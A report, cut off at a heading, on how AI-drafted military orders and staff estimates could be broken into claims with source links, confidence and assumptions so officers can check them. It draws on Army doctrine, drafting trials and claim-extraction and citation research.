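# Sources, Confidence and Assumptions in AI-Drafted Military Orders and Estimates

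## What an order or estimate contains and how it is checked

A military staff is the officers and soldiers who gather information, work out options and write documents for a commander. These documents, called staff products, include orders, estimates, briefings and timetables. Language models now write first drafts of many of them. AI agents, which are models that can search files, use other software and work through several steps without a new prompt for each, can produce a draft in minutes. Officers then have to check it. One proposal is to label every statement in a draft with its source, the drafter's confidence in it and the assumptions it rests on. Another is to write the order in a formal language that software can read and test. How much either helps depends on what staff products contain and how officers check them.

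### What a staff writes

*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, traces the American staff system to a Napoleonic model about 200 years old. Separate staff sections track personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics and communications. Three captains from the 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, take the division of work between commander and staff from Army Doctrine Publication 5-0, *The Operations Process*: the commander frames the problem, selects the decisive operation and accepts risk, while the staff keeps estimates, compares options and turns guidance into documents.

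US Army staffs plan using the seven-step military decision-making process, which starts when an order arrives from the headquarters above and ends when the unit publishes its own order. In the second step, mission analysis, the staff reads the higher order closely and records what the unit must do, what limits it, what it knows and what it has to assume. Headquarters that command several services follow a similar sequence, the joint planning process. They usually give the work to a temporary team drawn from different staff sections (Chapa and Cantu, 2025, *Human-Machine Planning*).

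The main final product is the operation order, a directive telling subordinate units what to do, when, where and why. It has five standard paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What it holds | Where a checker would look for the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Terrain, weather, enemy forces, friendly forces, units attached or detached | Intelligence reports, the higher headquarters' order, unit status reports |
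| Mission | One sentence: who, what, when, where and why | The higher order and the commander's decision |
| Execution | Commander's intent, concept of operations, tasks to each unit, coordinating instructions | The commander's guidance, map data, movement and timing calculations |
| Sustainment | Supply, transport, maintenance, personnel and medical support | Stock and maintenance records, consumption calculations |
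| Command and signal | Where the commander will be, who takes over if the commander falls, how units communicate | The communications plan, unit procedures |

Annexes on fires, engineering, intelligence and other subjects follow, and in a brigade order they often take up most of the pages. Much of the execution paragraph consists of instructions. An instruction such as "seize the crossroads by 0600" cannot be true or false, but it depends on statements that can be, such as that the company is able to reach the crossroads by then.

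A running estimate is a staff section's continuously updated assessment of the situation and the actions it allows. The logistics section's estimate records the fuel and ammunition on hand, expected consumption, vehicles out of service, and whether the section thinks it can support the plan. Army doctrine has each section record in its estimate the facts and assumptions it is working from, along with the state of friendly forces, enemy activity, civil considerations and its recommendations. Estimates may change by the hour and are rarely signed, so an error can remain in one for some time before it reaches an order.

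The section that wrote a paragraph or annex of a draft order checks it. The operations officer, who is responsible for the whole order, and the executive officer, who supervises the staff, both read the draft. The commander, or a representative the commander has authorised, signs it. Army doctrine also has the staff make two comparisons before signature. They compare the base order with its annexes to find gaps and contradictions, and compare the whole order with those of higher and neighbouring headquarters. These comparisons catch many errors, but they test only whether the documents agree. They would miss a wrongly calculated march time that the drafter had copied into the base order, the timetable and the movement annex, and the company would arrive late.

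### Facts and assumptions

Army Field Manual 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*, and Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, both have planners separate facts from assumptions. In Army usage, a fact is a statement that is true or that the staff currently believes to be true. In joint usage, an assumption is a supposition about the operational environment that planners take as true without positive proof because planning cannot continue without it. Doctrine provides tests for whether to include an assumption and calls for the staff to keep looking for information that will confirm or disprove it.

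The same sentence can state a fact or an assumption, depending on the evidence the staff holds. "The enemy has one company in the village" is a fact if a patrol counted the vehicles this morning. It is an assumption if nobody has looked since Tuesday and the staff must plan an attack anyway. The officer who wrote the sentence normally remembers which it was, but a later reader cannot tell unless the staff recorded it.

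Mission analysis produces a list of facts and a list of assumptions, and a plan written for a future contingency states its assumptions in the situation paragraph. But these lists are separate from the sentences that depend on them, so an officer who learns that an assumption has failed must work out from memory, or by rereading, which tasks and timings are affected.

### What AI agents draft in late 2026

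The American military now uses AI very widely. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) repeats a June 2026 figure that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, reached 1.5 million users in six months. The figure does not show how many of those users draft orders. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced an "Agent Network" for decision support from campaign planning to strikes, according to *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (Washington Technology, 2026). That article covers WarClaw, a commercial product whose maker advertises that it interprets intelligence reports and drafts documents and briefings. The French Army has built its own language model for staff officers, called Berthier. *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reported a plan to test the French command system in June 2026.

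The captains served on the staff of the division's 3rd Brigade, and their article for the Modern War Institute names five planning functions in which AI helped during a rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. When the division's order arrived, a tool extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from it, and the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour. In mission analysis, another tool produced a structured draft for the staff to correct. The third use, which the captains rate as the most important, was drafting the brigade order. The lead plans officer talked through the scheme of manoeuvre at a map for twenty minutes while a transcription tool recorded every word, and thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft in the correct format. AI tools then kept timelines, task lists and matrices consistent as the plan changed. Lastly, the executive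 officer had a tool generate awkward questions about the plan, such as what happens to the artillery schedule if the main effort breaches half an hour early.

The brigade produced three complete orders, each in about 23 hours. It did not use AI to choose a course of action, determine the commander's intent, authorise fires or sign anything. The captains say this pace is well above what most brigades manage at a training centre. They took part in the work and had no comparison group, so the figure shows only what one well-drilled staff achieved.

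The captains report that over the planning cycle the tools gave units the wrong designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that commanders use to control movement), invented plausibly named control measures that were not in the original order, and got time-and-distance calculations wrong by thirty to sixty minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors, and the captains credit training and discipline for that. They do not report how long it took to catch the errors, or how they would know if the chiefs had missed one.

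Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a more direct timing experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students carried out mission analysis by hand while two others built agents on Palantir's Vantage platform to do the same job from the same scenario. The fourteen took about five hours (the listed parts add up to five and a half). The pair took two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products. The experimenters themselves rated the agents' brief 60% equivalent to the human one, and 90% when they excluded slides that depended on maps and diagrams. Risk assessments were among the missing pieces, which the experimenters attributed to gaps in the agents' instructions.

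The two hours include no separate time for review. Fourteen people who argue over a task list for an afternoon do some of their checking as they go, but the pair had no such argument. The design of the agents also affects how the result can be checked. One agent read the scenario documents and wrote running estimates, tasks, facts and assumptions. A second did the intelligence work, and a third combined the outputs of both. The agent that wrote the final brief had no access to the original scenario and worked only from what the other agents had written. An officer who doubted a line on a slide would have had to go back through two layers of machine summary to reach the order it came from. The officer would also have had to check the sorting of facts from assumptions, because an agent had done that too.

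Officers may also use these tools where they are least able to correct them. Chapa and Cantu followed students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College through planning exercises in 2024 and 2025, using surveys and the vendor's usage data. Students used the language model most during mission analysis, and were more inclined to use it outside their own speciality. One Army artillery officer said he was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. It is sensible to seek help in an unfamiliar field, but the first person to read the draft then lacks the knowledge to spot a subtle mistake.

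Mistakes in AI-drafted plans tend to be subtle. In an Air Force experiment called DASH-2, staff using traditional methods wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, about 400 times the rate (Breaking Defense, 2025). Some of the AI plans were wrong. According to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, the general who described the test gave the example of a failure to choose the right sensor for the weather, and said that for the foreseeable future a human would have to confirm that plans were viable. If each check took five minutes, confirming the ten AI plans would take fifty minutes, about three times as long as the staff needed to write their three.

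Results improved in the next round, DASH-3. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the best machine-generated options were 97% viable, against 48% for human ones, and that the team saw no hallucinations. Better drafts leave less to fix, but a reviewer who does not know which three plans in a hundred are bad still has to check all hundred. Tools at lower levels have a weaker record. *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (Schroder, Raskin and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial platform, adapted to write courses of action for a battalion, that misinterpreted data and gave inconsistent outputs. Not everyone accepts that drafting amounts to analysis. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, November 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, as saying that automated analysis in the intelligence community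 "doesn't exist today", though AI does speed up research and data queries.

### Thunderforge and the 36% figure

The best-known planning programme is Thunderforge, run by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Scale AI, an AI contractor, leads it. When the contract was awarded in March 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the toolkit would combine Anduril's data-sharing system with language models from Microsoft and Scale AI, and that the first prototypes would go to Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. Indo-Pacific Command planned to use it in that year's Pacific Sentry, a tabletop exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). Besides drafting, several AI agents criticise a war plan from different angles and flag weaknesses that the human planners had neglected,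 according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted as beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*.

In October 2026 a speed figure began to circulate with the programme's name. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an item in Breaking Defense, reported that independent testing had found planning teams completing mission analysis 36% faster, with output as good as or better than that of control groups. The same item promotes an eBook from Scale AI, Thunderforge's lead contractor, titled *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. Scale AI also sponsors the eBook's sign-up page. The publicity identifies the tester only as "a leading defense research organization" and gives no details of how many teams took part, which tool they used or how the output was graded. Scale AI's longer paper of July 2026, *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), omits the figure and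 defers operational evidence to later papers.

The claim is also broader on the sign-up page, which applies the 36% to "strategic and operational planning time", although mission analysis is only one of several planning steps. If mission analysis takes five hours, as it did for the fourteen students, in a 23-hour planning cycle like the brigade's, cutting that by 36% saves 1.8 hours, or about 8% of the cycle.

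Even if accurate, the 36% figure measures only the time taken to produce a draft. Someone must have graded the output to call it equal or better, and that grading is the closest thing in the test to a review, but the publicity gives no time for it. The figure is compatible with a real saving across the whole process, but a planning team could also finish its draft 36% sooner and hand its executive officer a document that takes longer to verify than before.

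### Why a fluent draft is slow to check

To check a statement, a reviewer has to find the evidence and then judge whether the statement follows from it. In staff products, finding the evidence often takes longer. For example, a draft may have a company reaching its attack position in 60 minutes. To test that, an officer needs the route, its length, and the speed the unit can keep up in the dark. If the route is 30 kilometres and the night speed is 20 kilometres an hour, the march takes 90 minutes. The division takes a few seconds, but finding the distance on an overlay and the speed in a movement table may take ten minutes, even when the draft is right.

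The brigade's other errors take different amounts of work to find. A reviewer can catch a wrong unit designation by checking the task organisation, which is a single page. An invented control measure is harder to catch because the reviewer has to read the whole higher order to confirm that it does not appear there.

People cope with this by checking selectively. A chief of operations who reads a lieutenant's draft knows where lieutenants go wrong, notices vague sentences and blank spaces, and can ask the author about them. AI-written drafts give few such cues. They are polished, correct in style and sometimes false, with nothing to mark the false parts, a problem the captains call "hidden confidence." The captains valued AI tools that keep every product aligned, but such a tool also repeats a single error across the order, the matrix and the timeline, so staffs can't catch it by comparing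 the documents, as they have long done.

Giving the reviewer the final say does not ensure that the draft is checked, either. A planning tool for military cyber teams, described in DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *DAF MIT AI Accelerator Phantom projects show human expertise remains central*, lets its users edit the draft and accept or reject each proposed change. That keeps a person in charge of the text, but the person can accept a change without looking anything up.

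As a rough estimate, if an order holds 200 statements worth checking and each takes three minutes to trace, tracing them all takes ten hours. The brigade had about 23 hours for each order, because it followed the Army's rule that a headquarters uses one third of the available time and leaves two thirds to its subordinates. No staff will spend ten of those hours looking things up, so it will check a sample of the statements or trust them unchecked.

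Annotation is meant to reduce the time spent finding what a claim rests on. A claim is one statement in a draft that can be judged right or wrong on its own, such as the march time above. An annotation is the information attached to a claim: its source, the confidence behind it, and the assumptions it depends on. A source link within the annotation points to the exact passage, data record or calculation on which the claim is said to rest. Links to the route overlay and the movement table cut the officer's ten minutes to one. Contractors have adopted similar language. In its paper for NATO readers, Scale AI says staff should be able to reconstruct the inputs, sources, assumptions and uncertainty behind a machine's output.

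But the model that got the march time wrong can also supply the link. Suppose it calculated the draft's 60 minutes from a speed of 30 kilometres an hour and cited the movement table, which does list 30, but in the row for daylight. The link opens and the arithmetic is correct. An officer who reads the row heading will find the mistake faster than without the link, but one who sees the citation and moves on will have signed off an error that now looks better documented. Experiments on reviewers suggest that both happen, which raises the question of whether annotation reduces the work of checking a draft or only makes the draft look checked.

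## Dividing a draft into claims that can be checked

A sentence in an order often makes several claims, and a single source link on the whole sentence leaves the reader to guess which of them it covers. Building the annotation format therefore starts with dividing the draft into claims.

In a hypothetical river crossing, an AI agent has drafted this sentence: "The battalion can cross at Bridge 4 by 0400, before the enemy reserve can reach it." No document will confirm the sentence as written. It is true only if the bridge can bear the vehicles, they can all cross by 0400, and the reserve is as far away and as slow as the agent assumed.

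### From sentences to claims

People who fact-check AI-written text have the same problem. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a procedure in which a language model works through a text sentence by sentence. The model first decides whether a sentence contains anything verifiable and removes the rest. It then looks for ambiguous wording and uses the surrounding text to settle the meaning, provided readers would probably agree on it. Finally, it splits the sentence into claims and adds the context each one needs to stand alone, putting inferred words in square brackets.

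In the battalion's sentence, "cross by 0400" could mean that the first vehicle is over by then or that the last one is, a difference of about an hour. If the movement table has the last vehicle clearing the bridge at 0400, the second meaning is correct. The sentence then contains two claims: "[All 80 vehicles of] the battalion can cross [the river] at Bridge 4 by 0400" and "The enemy reserve cannot reach Bridge 4 by 0400." The bracketed words are worth checking because the program inferred them.

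Claimify sets aside any sentence whose meaning it cannot determine, even if parts of the sentence are clear. That is reasonable for a web answer, but a staff tool should send the sentence back to the drafter, because a company commander may have to act on it.

Metropolitansky and Larson test whether a claim has enough context by searching for evidence on two versions, one as extracted and one with all the context written in. Missing context matters if the verdict changes. For claims extracted by Claimify, it changed in about 12% of cases. In another 7 to 8%, both versions were supported, but the evidence found for the short version did not support the full one. The three other methods they tested did slightly worse. A staff would have this problem if the neighbouring brigade also had a Bridge 4, and a search on the claim "Bridge 4 has a 70-tonne rating" returned a report on the wrong bridge.

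### Kinds of claim and the checks they need

Claims that look alike on the page can need quite different checks, so each record should state what kind of claim it holds.

| Kind | Example | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Reported fact | Bridge 4 has a 70-tonne rating | Finds the report, reads its date and confirms that it concerns this bridge |
| Calculation | 80 vehicles at one every 45 seconds take 60 minutes | Repeats the sum and traces each input |
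| Rule from doctrine | A vehicle may use a bridge if its weight does not exceed the rating | Finds the rule in the current manual and confirms that it covers the case |
| Judgement | The reserve will move at about 20 km/h | Has a qualified officer weigh the evidence, including any against it |
| Assumption | The reserve will not start before 0300 | Asks whether planning needs it, whether it is plausible and what would disprove it |
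| Task | A Company secures the approach to Bridge 4 by 0230 | Confirms who gave the task and tests the reasons for it |

A reviewer who searches the source documents for a calculated figure will not find it, and may wrongly conclude that the model made it up. Derived claims like this are common. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) used software to sort the claims in AI-written reports on cryptocurrency markets. Depending on the model, 62 to 75% of the claims appeared directly in the retrieved data, and the model had derived another 23 to 33% by arithmetic or simple reasoning.

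Judgements are harder for models as well as for reviewers. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on mission analysis. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good brief. Each requirement covered a single point, so "protect infrastructure and deter sabotage" became two. The models' briefs met 58% of the requirements when one document stated the answer, 49% when the model had to combine several facts, and 33% when it had to infer a judgement that no document stated.

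The drafting agent will usually apply the label too, and it may mislabel an assumption as a reported fact, which would lead the reviewer to make the wrong check. The same experts also listed mistakes that a brief should avoid, such as treating an attribution held with moderate confidence as confirmed. The models made these mistakes in more than a quarter of the places where they could have.

A task is an instruction, so it cannot be true or false, and the reviewer has to check the claims behind it. One claim is that the company can do the task. Another is that somebody with authority gave it, which the reviewer can confirm in the commander's guidance or the higher order. Claim-extraction software written for fact-checking tends to ignore instructions. One of the methods that Metropolitansky and Larson tested classes imperatives as non-claims, and they treat recommendations about what someone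 ought to do as unverifiable. Without modification, such software would discard much of the execution paragraph. A staff version has to record each task and prompt the drafter for the reasons behind it.

### The river crossing as twelve records

Neither of the two claims in the battalion's sentence includes a weight, a distance or a speed. Those figures are part of the drafter's working, and extraction software cannot recover them from the sentence, so the drafting agent has to write them out. Here is the full set.

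| No. | Claim | Kind | Rests on | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The battalion's heaviest vehicle weighs 60 tonnes | Reported fact | – | Look up its weight as loaded for this operation |
| 2 | Bridge 4 has a 70-tonne rating | Reported fact | – | Read the engineers' report and its date |
| 3 | A vehicle may use a bridge if its weight does not exceed the rating | Rule from doctrine | – | Read the rule and its conditions |
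| 4 | 80 vehicles have to cross | Reported fact | – | Count them against the units named in the order |
| 5 | Vehicles cross at one every 45 seconds | Rule from doctrine | – | Find the planning rate and the conditions it covers |
| 6 | The first vehicle starts across at 0300 | Task | – | Test whether the leading company can be there by then |
| 7 | The last vehicle is across at 0400 | Calculation | 4, 5, 6 | 80 × 45 seconds = 3,600 seconds = 60 minutes |
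| 8 | The enemy reserve is 60 km from Bridge 4 by road | Reported fact | – | Read the sighting report and measure the route |
| 9 | The reserve moves at 20 km/h | Judgement | – | Ask the intelligence officer what supports the speed |
| 10 | The reserve does not start before 0300 | Assumption | – | Ask what would show it to be wrong |
| 11 | If the reserve starts at 0300, it reaches Bridge 4 at 0600 | Calculation | 8, 9 | 60 km ÷ 20 km/h = 3 hours |
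| 12 | The battalion can cross at Bridge 4 by 0400, before the reserve can reach it | Judgement | 1–3, 7, 10, 11 | Ask whether those records are enough to show it |

On these figures the heaviest vehicle is 10 tonnes inside the limit and the battalion is over two hours before the reserve arrives. (Army engineers actually compare load classes, which take account of axle spacing as well as weight. The example uses tonnes to keep the sum simple.)

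The claim about the reserve's arrival time has to keep its "if". *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) likewise tells its annotators to treat a statement of the form "If X, Y" as one claim, even though it looks like two. The conditional follows from the distance and the speed, and it stays true even if the reserve actually leaves at midnight and arrives at 0300, as the first vehicle starts across. Without the "if", the record would present a prediction of what the enemy will do as fact. Conditions that the drafter never wrote down, such as the bridge still standing at 0300, have no record.

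This sentence would take 36 minutes to check at three minutes a record, the rough figure used earlier for tracing one statement. Software can redo the two sums, and a staff can reuse the vehicle weights and numbers to check other sentences. Even so, it would not have time to check twelve records for every line of an order.

### How fine to cut

Splitting a draft into smaller claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson divide the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags into one claim per state, then show that the splitting could continue down to "California exists". They leave claim size out of their quality tests for that reason, and because earlier studies did not find that smaller claims consistently improve fact-checking.

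Claims that are too large also let errors through. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the checking model repeatedly treated a statement with several parts as one unit and passed it when the evidence supported only some of them. If the river-crossing sentence were a single record with a link to the engineers' report, a reviewer could easily approve the timing based on evidence only about the load.

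Very small claims lose the conditions that made them true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps these conditions by splitting each claim into a base fact and qualifiers, such as time and place, that a checker can mark right or wrong one by one. The bridge record would read "Bridge 4 has a 70-tonne rating", with "as of Tuesday" and "one vehicle at a time" as qualifiers. If only the date is wrong, the reviewer can see that. On 157 AI-written biographies, the method's accuracy scores were 4 to 10% closer to human ratings than those of a method that leaves the conditions inside the sentence, a modest gain.

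Splitting a claim helps when it sends the reviewer to better evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped considerably when each part had its own evidence and a reliable verdict. When the evidence related only to the whole claim, or the verdicts on the parts were unreliable, splitting helped less and sometimes hurt. A workable rule for a staff is to stop when a further split would not change where the officer looks or who has to judge. The vehicle's weight and the bridge's rating come from different documents, so they need separate records, but the fact that the battalion has vehicles does not need one.

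An inference can also fail when every claim it rests on is true. Suppose the 70-tonne rating does apply to one vehicle at a time, and each vehicle takes 60 seconds to cross. The weight, the rating and the planning rate would all match their documents, and the multiplication would be right. But if a vehicle started across every 45 seconds, two 60-tonne tanks could be on the bridge together, a load of 120 tonnes. Sending the vehicles across one at a time would take 80 minutes, so the last one would clear the bridge at 0420.

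Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested checkers on this weakness. They rearranged the events in summaries of books and television episodes so that each event remained true but the story implied false causes. FactScore, a checker that splits a text into small facts and verifies each one, scored about 50% at telling the honest versions from the misleading ones, no better than guessing. The same language model scored 64% when it read each text whole. That model was small and has since been overtaken, so the 64% is out of date. But FactScore's weakness is in its design, because a checker that never compares claims with one another cannot detect that their order is wrong.

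The table addresses this by giving the inferences that join the claims their own records. The "Rests on" column lists the records the conclusion uses, and the reviewer checks whether they are enough to support it. An officer who knows bridges would probably notice that none of them deals with spacing.

### How well software extracts claims

Researchers score extraction software against a reference list of the claims in a text. Precision is the share of extracted claims that match one on the list. Recall is the share of claims on the list that the software found. If an officer lists twelve claims in a paragraph and the software returns ten, nine of which match, precision is 9/10, or 0.90, and recall is 9/12, or 0.75.

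In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) ran this test on part of an interface for asking questions about research papers. Twenty-six researchers later tried the interface. For the test, the team gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a passage and ten example claims and asked it to extract every claim from the passage. They counted two claims as matching when their score for similarity in meaning exceeded 0.9.

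| Dataset | Reference list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciClaimHunt, 50 paragraphs from research papers | Claims that an older language model wrote | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| BioClaimDetect, 50 biomedical abstracts | Sentences that people marked as claims | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The precision figures are probably too low. Neither reference list was complete, and the software split sentences into smaller claims than the lists did, so a valid claim could count as an error because it was not listed. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues checked the unmatched claims by hand, most were valid. They attributed the low recall on SciClaimHunt to mistakes in its machine-written list, which is plausible but untested. The matching method may also inflate the software's scores, since a similarity measure can rate two sentences as almost identical when they differ only in a number, such as 60 tonnes and 70 tonnes.

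Recall matters more than precision for a staff. An unnecessary record takes the reviewer a few minutes, but a reviewer who works from the list will never reach a claim that the software missed. At a recall of 0.88 the software misses about one claim in eight, and at 0.62 nearly four in ten.

Other tests suggest that software seldom distorts the claims it does extract. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 extracted claims, of which one contradicted the original text and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. In *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking AI answers to veterinary questions, 11 of 120 passages had errors in how they were split into claims, including five slight shifts in meaning. Correcting these errors changed the average score across all 120 passages by only 0.006.

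Completeness varies much more than accuracy. In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, about 99% of the claims from both Claimify and a rival method, VeriScore, followed from the source text, but Claimify captured 88% of the verifiable details and VeriScore 56%. None of these tests used staff papers, which are full of abbreviations, tables and references to map overlays. A staff can guard against the worst gaps by having software flag every sentence in the draft that has neither a record nor a note that it contains nothing to check.

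### What the list leaves out

Even a perfect list of claims covers only what the draft contains. Suppose the intelligence summary also reports a second enemy company 15 kilometres from Bridge 4, and the drafting agent leaves it out. At 20 km/h that company needs 45 minutes, so if it starts at 0300 it arrives at 0345, with 20 of the battalion's vehicles still to cross. All the looked-up facts and both sums would pass their checks, but the plan would still be wrong. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no passage to inspect, so a summary can lack a condition that changes its meaning even when every statement in it has support.

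Omissions are the most common fault in AI-written briefs. The best of the twenty models in the mission analysis test got 62% of the requirements right. About 60% of the failures were plain omissions, and under 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements, although the software that sorted the failures could not classify 28% of them. The test included no briefs by human staffs, so it does not show whether officers would leave out less. A 3,000-word limit also forced the models to choose what to include. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical review with a similar pattern, in which clinicians checked 147 AI summaries of patient records and found 46 omissions and five unsupported statements.

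Asking another model whether anything is missing does little good. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight designs of model reviewer, all without extended reasoning, on 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair contained a sound note and a copy with one known fault. The reviewers scored the faulty note lower in 79 to 94% of pairs when the fault was something added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when it was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%.

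Starting from the source helped. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts established in the consultation and then check each one against the note. One version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the sound ones. Another flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, and named the missing fact each time. Even the more sensitive version missed more than 60% of the faulty notes. Both versions failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the same note, which is a serious limit for orders because they repeat facts. The second enemy company might appear in the intelligence annex but not in the crossing plan, so the check has to cover the paragraph that depends on the fact as well as the whole document.

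To find omissions in a staff product, a tool would extract claims from the higher order, the intelligence summary and the running estimates, match them to the draft's records, and show the reviewer the unmatched claims. The PaperTrail interface does this for research papers, with a panel of relevant claims that the answer omitted. The method is difficult to use for an order because most of the unmatched claims do not belong in it.

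To find omissions, Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences doctors carry into their summaries. Their software ranks the sentences in a new patient's notes, checks the top 100 against the AI summary and lists those the summary does not cover. Two doctors reviewed the first ten candidates for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.64 of the ten as real omissions, but both confirmed only 2.84. Nobody read the full records, so the number of omissions the software missed is unknown.

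A brigade has far fewer past orders to learn from, but it can use more direct tests. Every task in the higher order should have a counterpart in the draft or a stated reason for its absence. The draft's figures can also narrow the search for enemy units it has missed. At 20 km/h, a unit that leaves at 0300 can interfere before 0400 only if it starts within 20 kilometres of the bridge. Software can list every reported unit inside that distance and compare the list with the plan. That search would find the second company, but not an unreported unit.

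## Linking each claim to its source and testing the link

Nine of the twelve records for the river crossing have a dash in the "Rests on" column. Three of those nine are a task, a judgement and an assumption, which an officer has to weigh. The other six are reported facts and rules from doctrine, and each needs a source link.

A link can lead to a real passage and still mislead. In the example, the engineers' report reads: "Bridge 4 carries 70 tonnes. Only one vehicle may be on the bridge at a time." The drafting agent links its 70-tonne rating to this report, which does give that figure. But the plan sends vehicles across at 45-second intervals, and each takes 60 seconds to cross, so two vehicles would be on the bridge at once.

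### What a link should record

American intelligence agencies had rules for citing sources long before language models wrote drafts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets them out in Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. The current version dates from January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) index of directives. The directive requires an endnote wherever a judgement, an estimate or a stated level of confidence depends on a source. The endnote gives the source's originator, title, date, page and classification, and an identifier that leads to one document only. Unless the main text already has one, the endnote must also include a source descriptor, a short note on anything that affects the source's quality, such as its access, its possible bias or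 the age of its information.

The directive covers analysis that intelligence agencies publish for outside readers, so it does not bind a battalion staff. In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, it lets an agency publish without full sourcing if the agency reissues the product with the sources within 30 days. That exception would not suit the battalion, which will have crossed the river well before then, so its draft has to include the links from the start.

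For software, the more useful precedent is ODNI's *Intelligence Community Abstract Data Definition Version 2 (IC.ADD.V2)* (2011), which breaks a citation into separate fields. The fields that matter most to a staff are filled in below for the bridge example, with invented details.

| Field in the 2011 standard | What it records | Bridge 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sourced Content | The words in the draft that the link covers | "Bridge 4 has a 70-tonne rating" |
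| Identifier | The document, without ambiguity | Engineer report 12, version 2 |
| Segment Referenced | The part of the document | Paragraph 3, both sentences |
| Date of Information | The time the information describes | Tuesday 1500, the engineers' inspection |
| Issued | The date of publication | Tuesday 2100 |
| Consulted | When the drafter used the document | Wednesday 1000 |
| Source Descriptor | What affects its quality | Engineers measured the span on site; the river was rising |

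Three of these fields hold dates. An officer who sees only that the agent read the report on Wednesday may think the information is a day newer than it is.

A staff tool also needs to keep a copy of the passage as the agent read it. Directive 206 requires agencies to keep a record, normally for at least a year, of any source that may change or disappear, such as a web posting or a telephone call. A running estimate also changes, so a link to it may open on different text from what the agent read.

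The other is a place for calculations, which neither set of citation fields provides. The record for the crossing time should hold the full calculation, with a pointer to the record behind each input, so that software can redo it when an input changes.

ODNI has also begun to deal with AI. Its index, *Intelligence Community Directives*, lists Directive 206 together with a supplement on public and commercial data. Federal News Network reported that the office signed a new version of the supplement in December 2024 and that it covers how agencies cite AI-powered services. According to Pangea Research, the supplement tells analysts how to document their use of an AI tool, which Directive 206 does not. But knowing that an AI tool was used does not help anyone check a bridge rating, so the link still has to lead to the engineers.

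### Citing while writing

The easiest way to get links is to have the model cite sources as it writes, which adds a little text and a slight delay. Models usually do this. In the cryptocurrency reports that Eswaran and colleagues studied, 87 to 97% of factual claims carried a citation, depending on the model. That figure doesn't measure whether the citations support the claims.

In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the links between claims and sources. They gave models a question and several documents, and asked for an answer in which every sentence carried tags. Each tag identified a document, a sentence in it, and one of three relations. A quotation copies or closely paraphrases the source sentence, a compression summarises one or more source sentences, and an inference states a conclusion that follows from them.

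The relation between a claim and its source determines how the reviewing officer checks it. "Bridge 4 has a 70-tonne rating" is a quotation, so the officer compares its wording with the source. "The battalion can send a vehicle across every 45 seconds" would be an inference from the same paragraph, so the officer has to judge whether it follows.

GPT-4o proposed tags for the reference answers, annotators screened the tags, and three experts checked that the cited sentences fully supported each answer sentence. Scores are F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure out of 100. A tag counted as correct only if its document, sentence and relation all matched the reference.

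| Model | Answers in the required format | F1 for links |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.9% | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, before special training | 100% | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 43 |
| GLM-4.5 | 98.6% | 45 |
| GenProve (Qwen3-8B after training) | 99.9% | 51 |

Nearly all of these answers would have passed schema validation, which tests only the form of a message. Inferences were harder for the models than quotations, a problem for staff work, where the conclusions matter most.

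The scores understate how many links would help a reader. A model got no credit if it cited a different but equally good sentence, or labeled a compression as an inference. When Wei and colleagues counted only whether the document was right, their trained model scored 92, so it usually found the right document but often missed the expected sentence or relation. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

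When Wei and colleagues trained the model with rewards for its links alone, its link score rose to 60 but its answers got much worse.

### Asking afterwards

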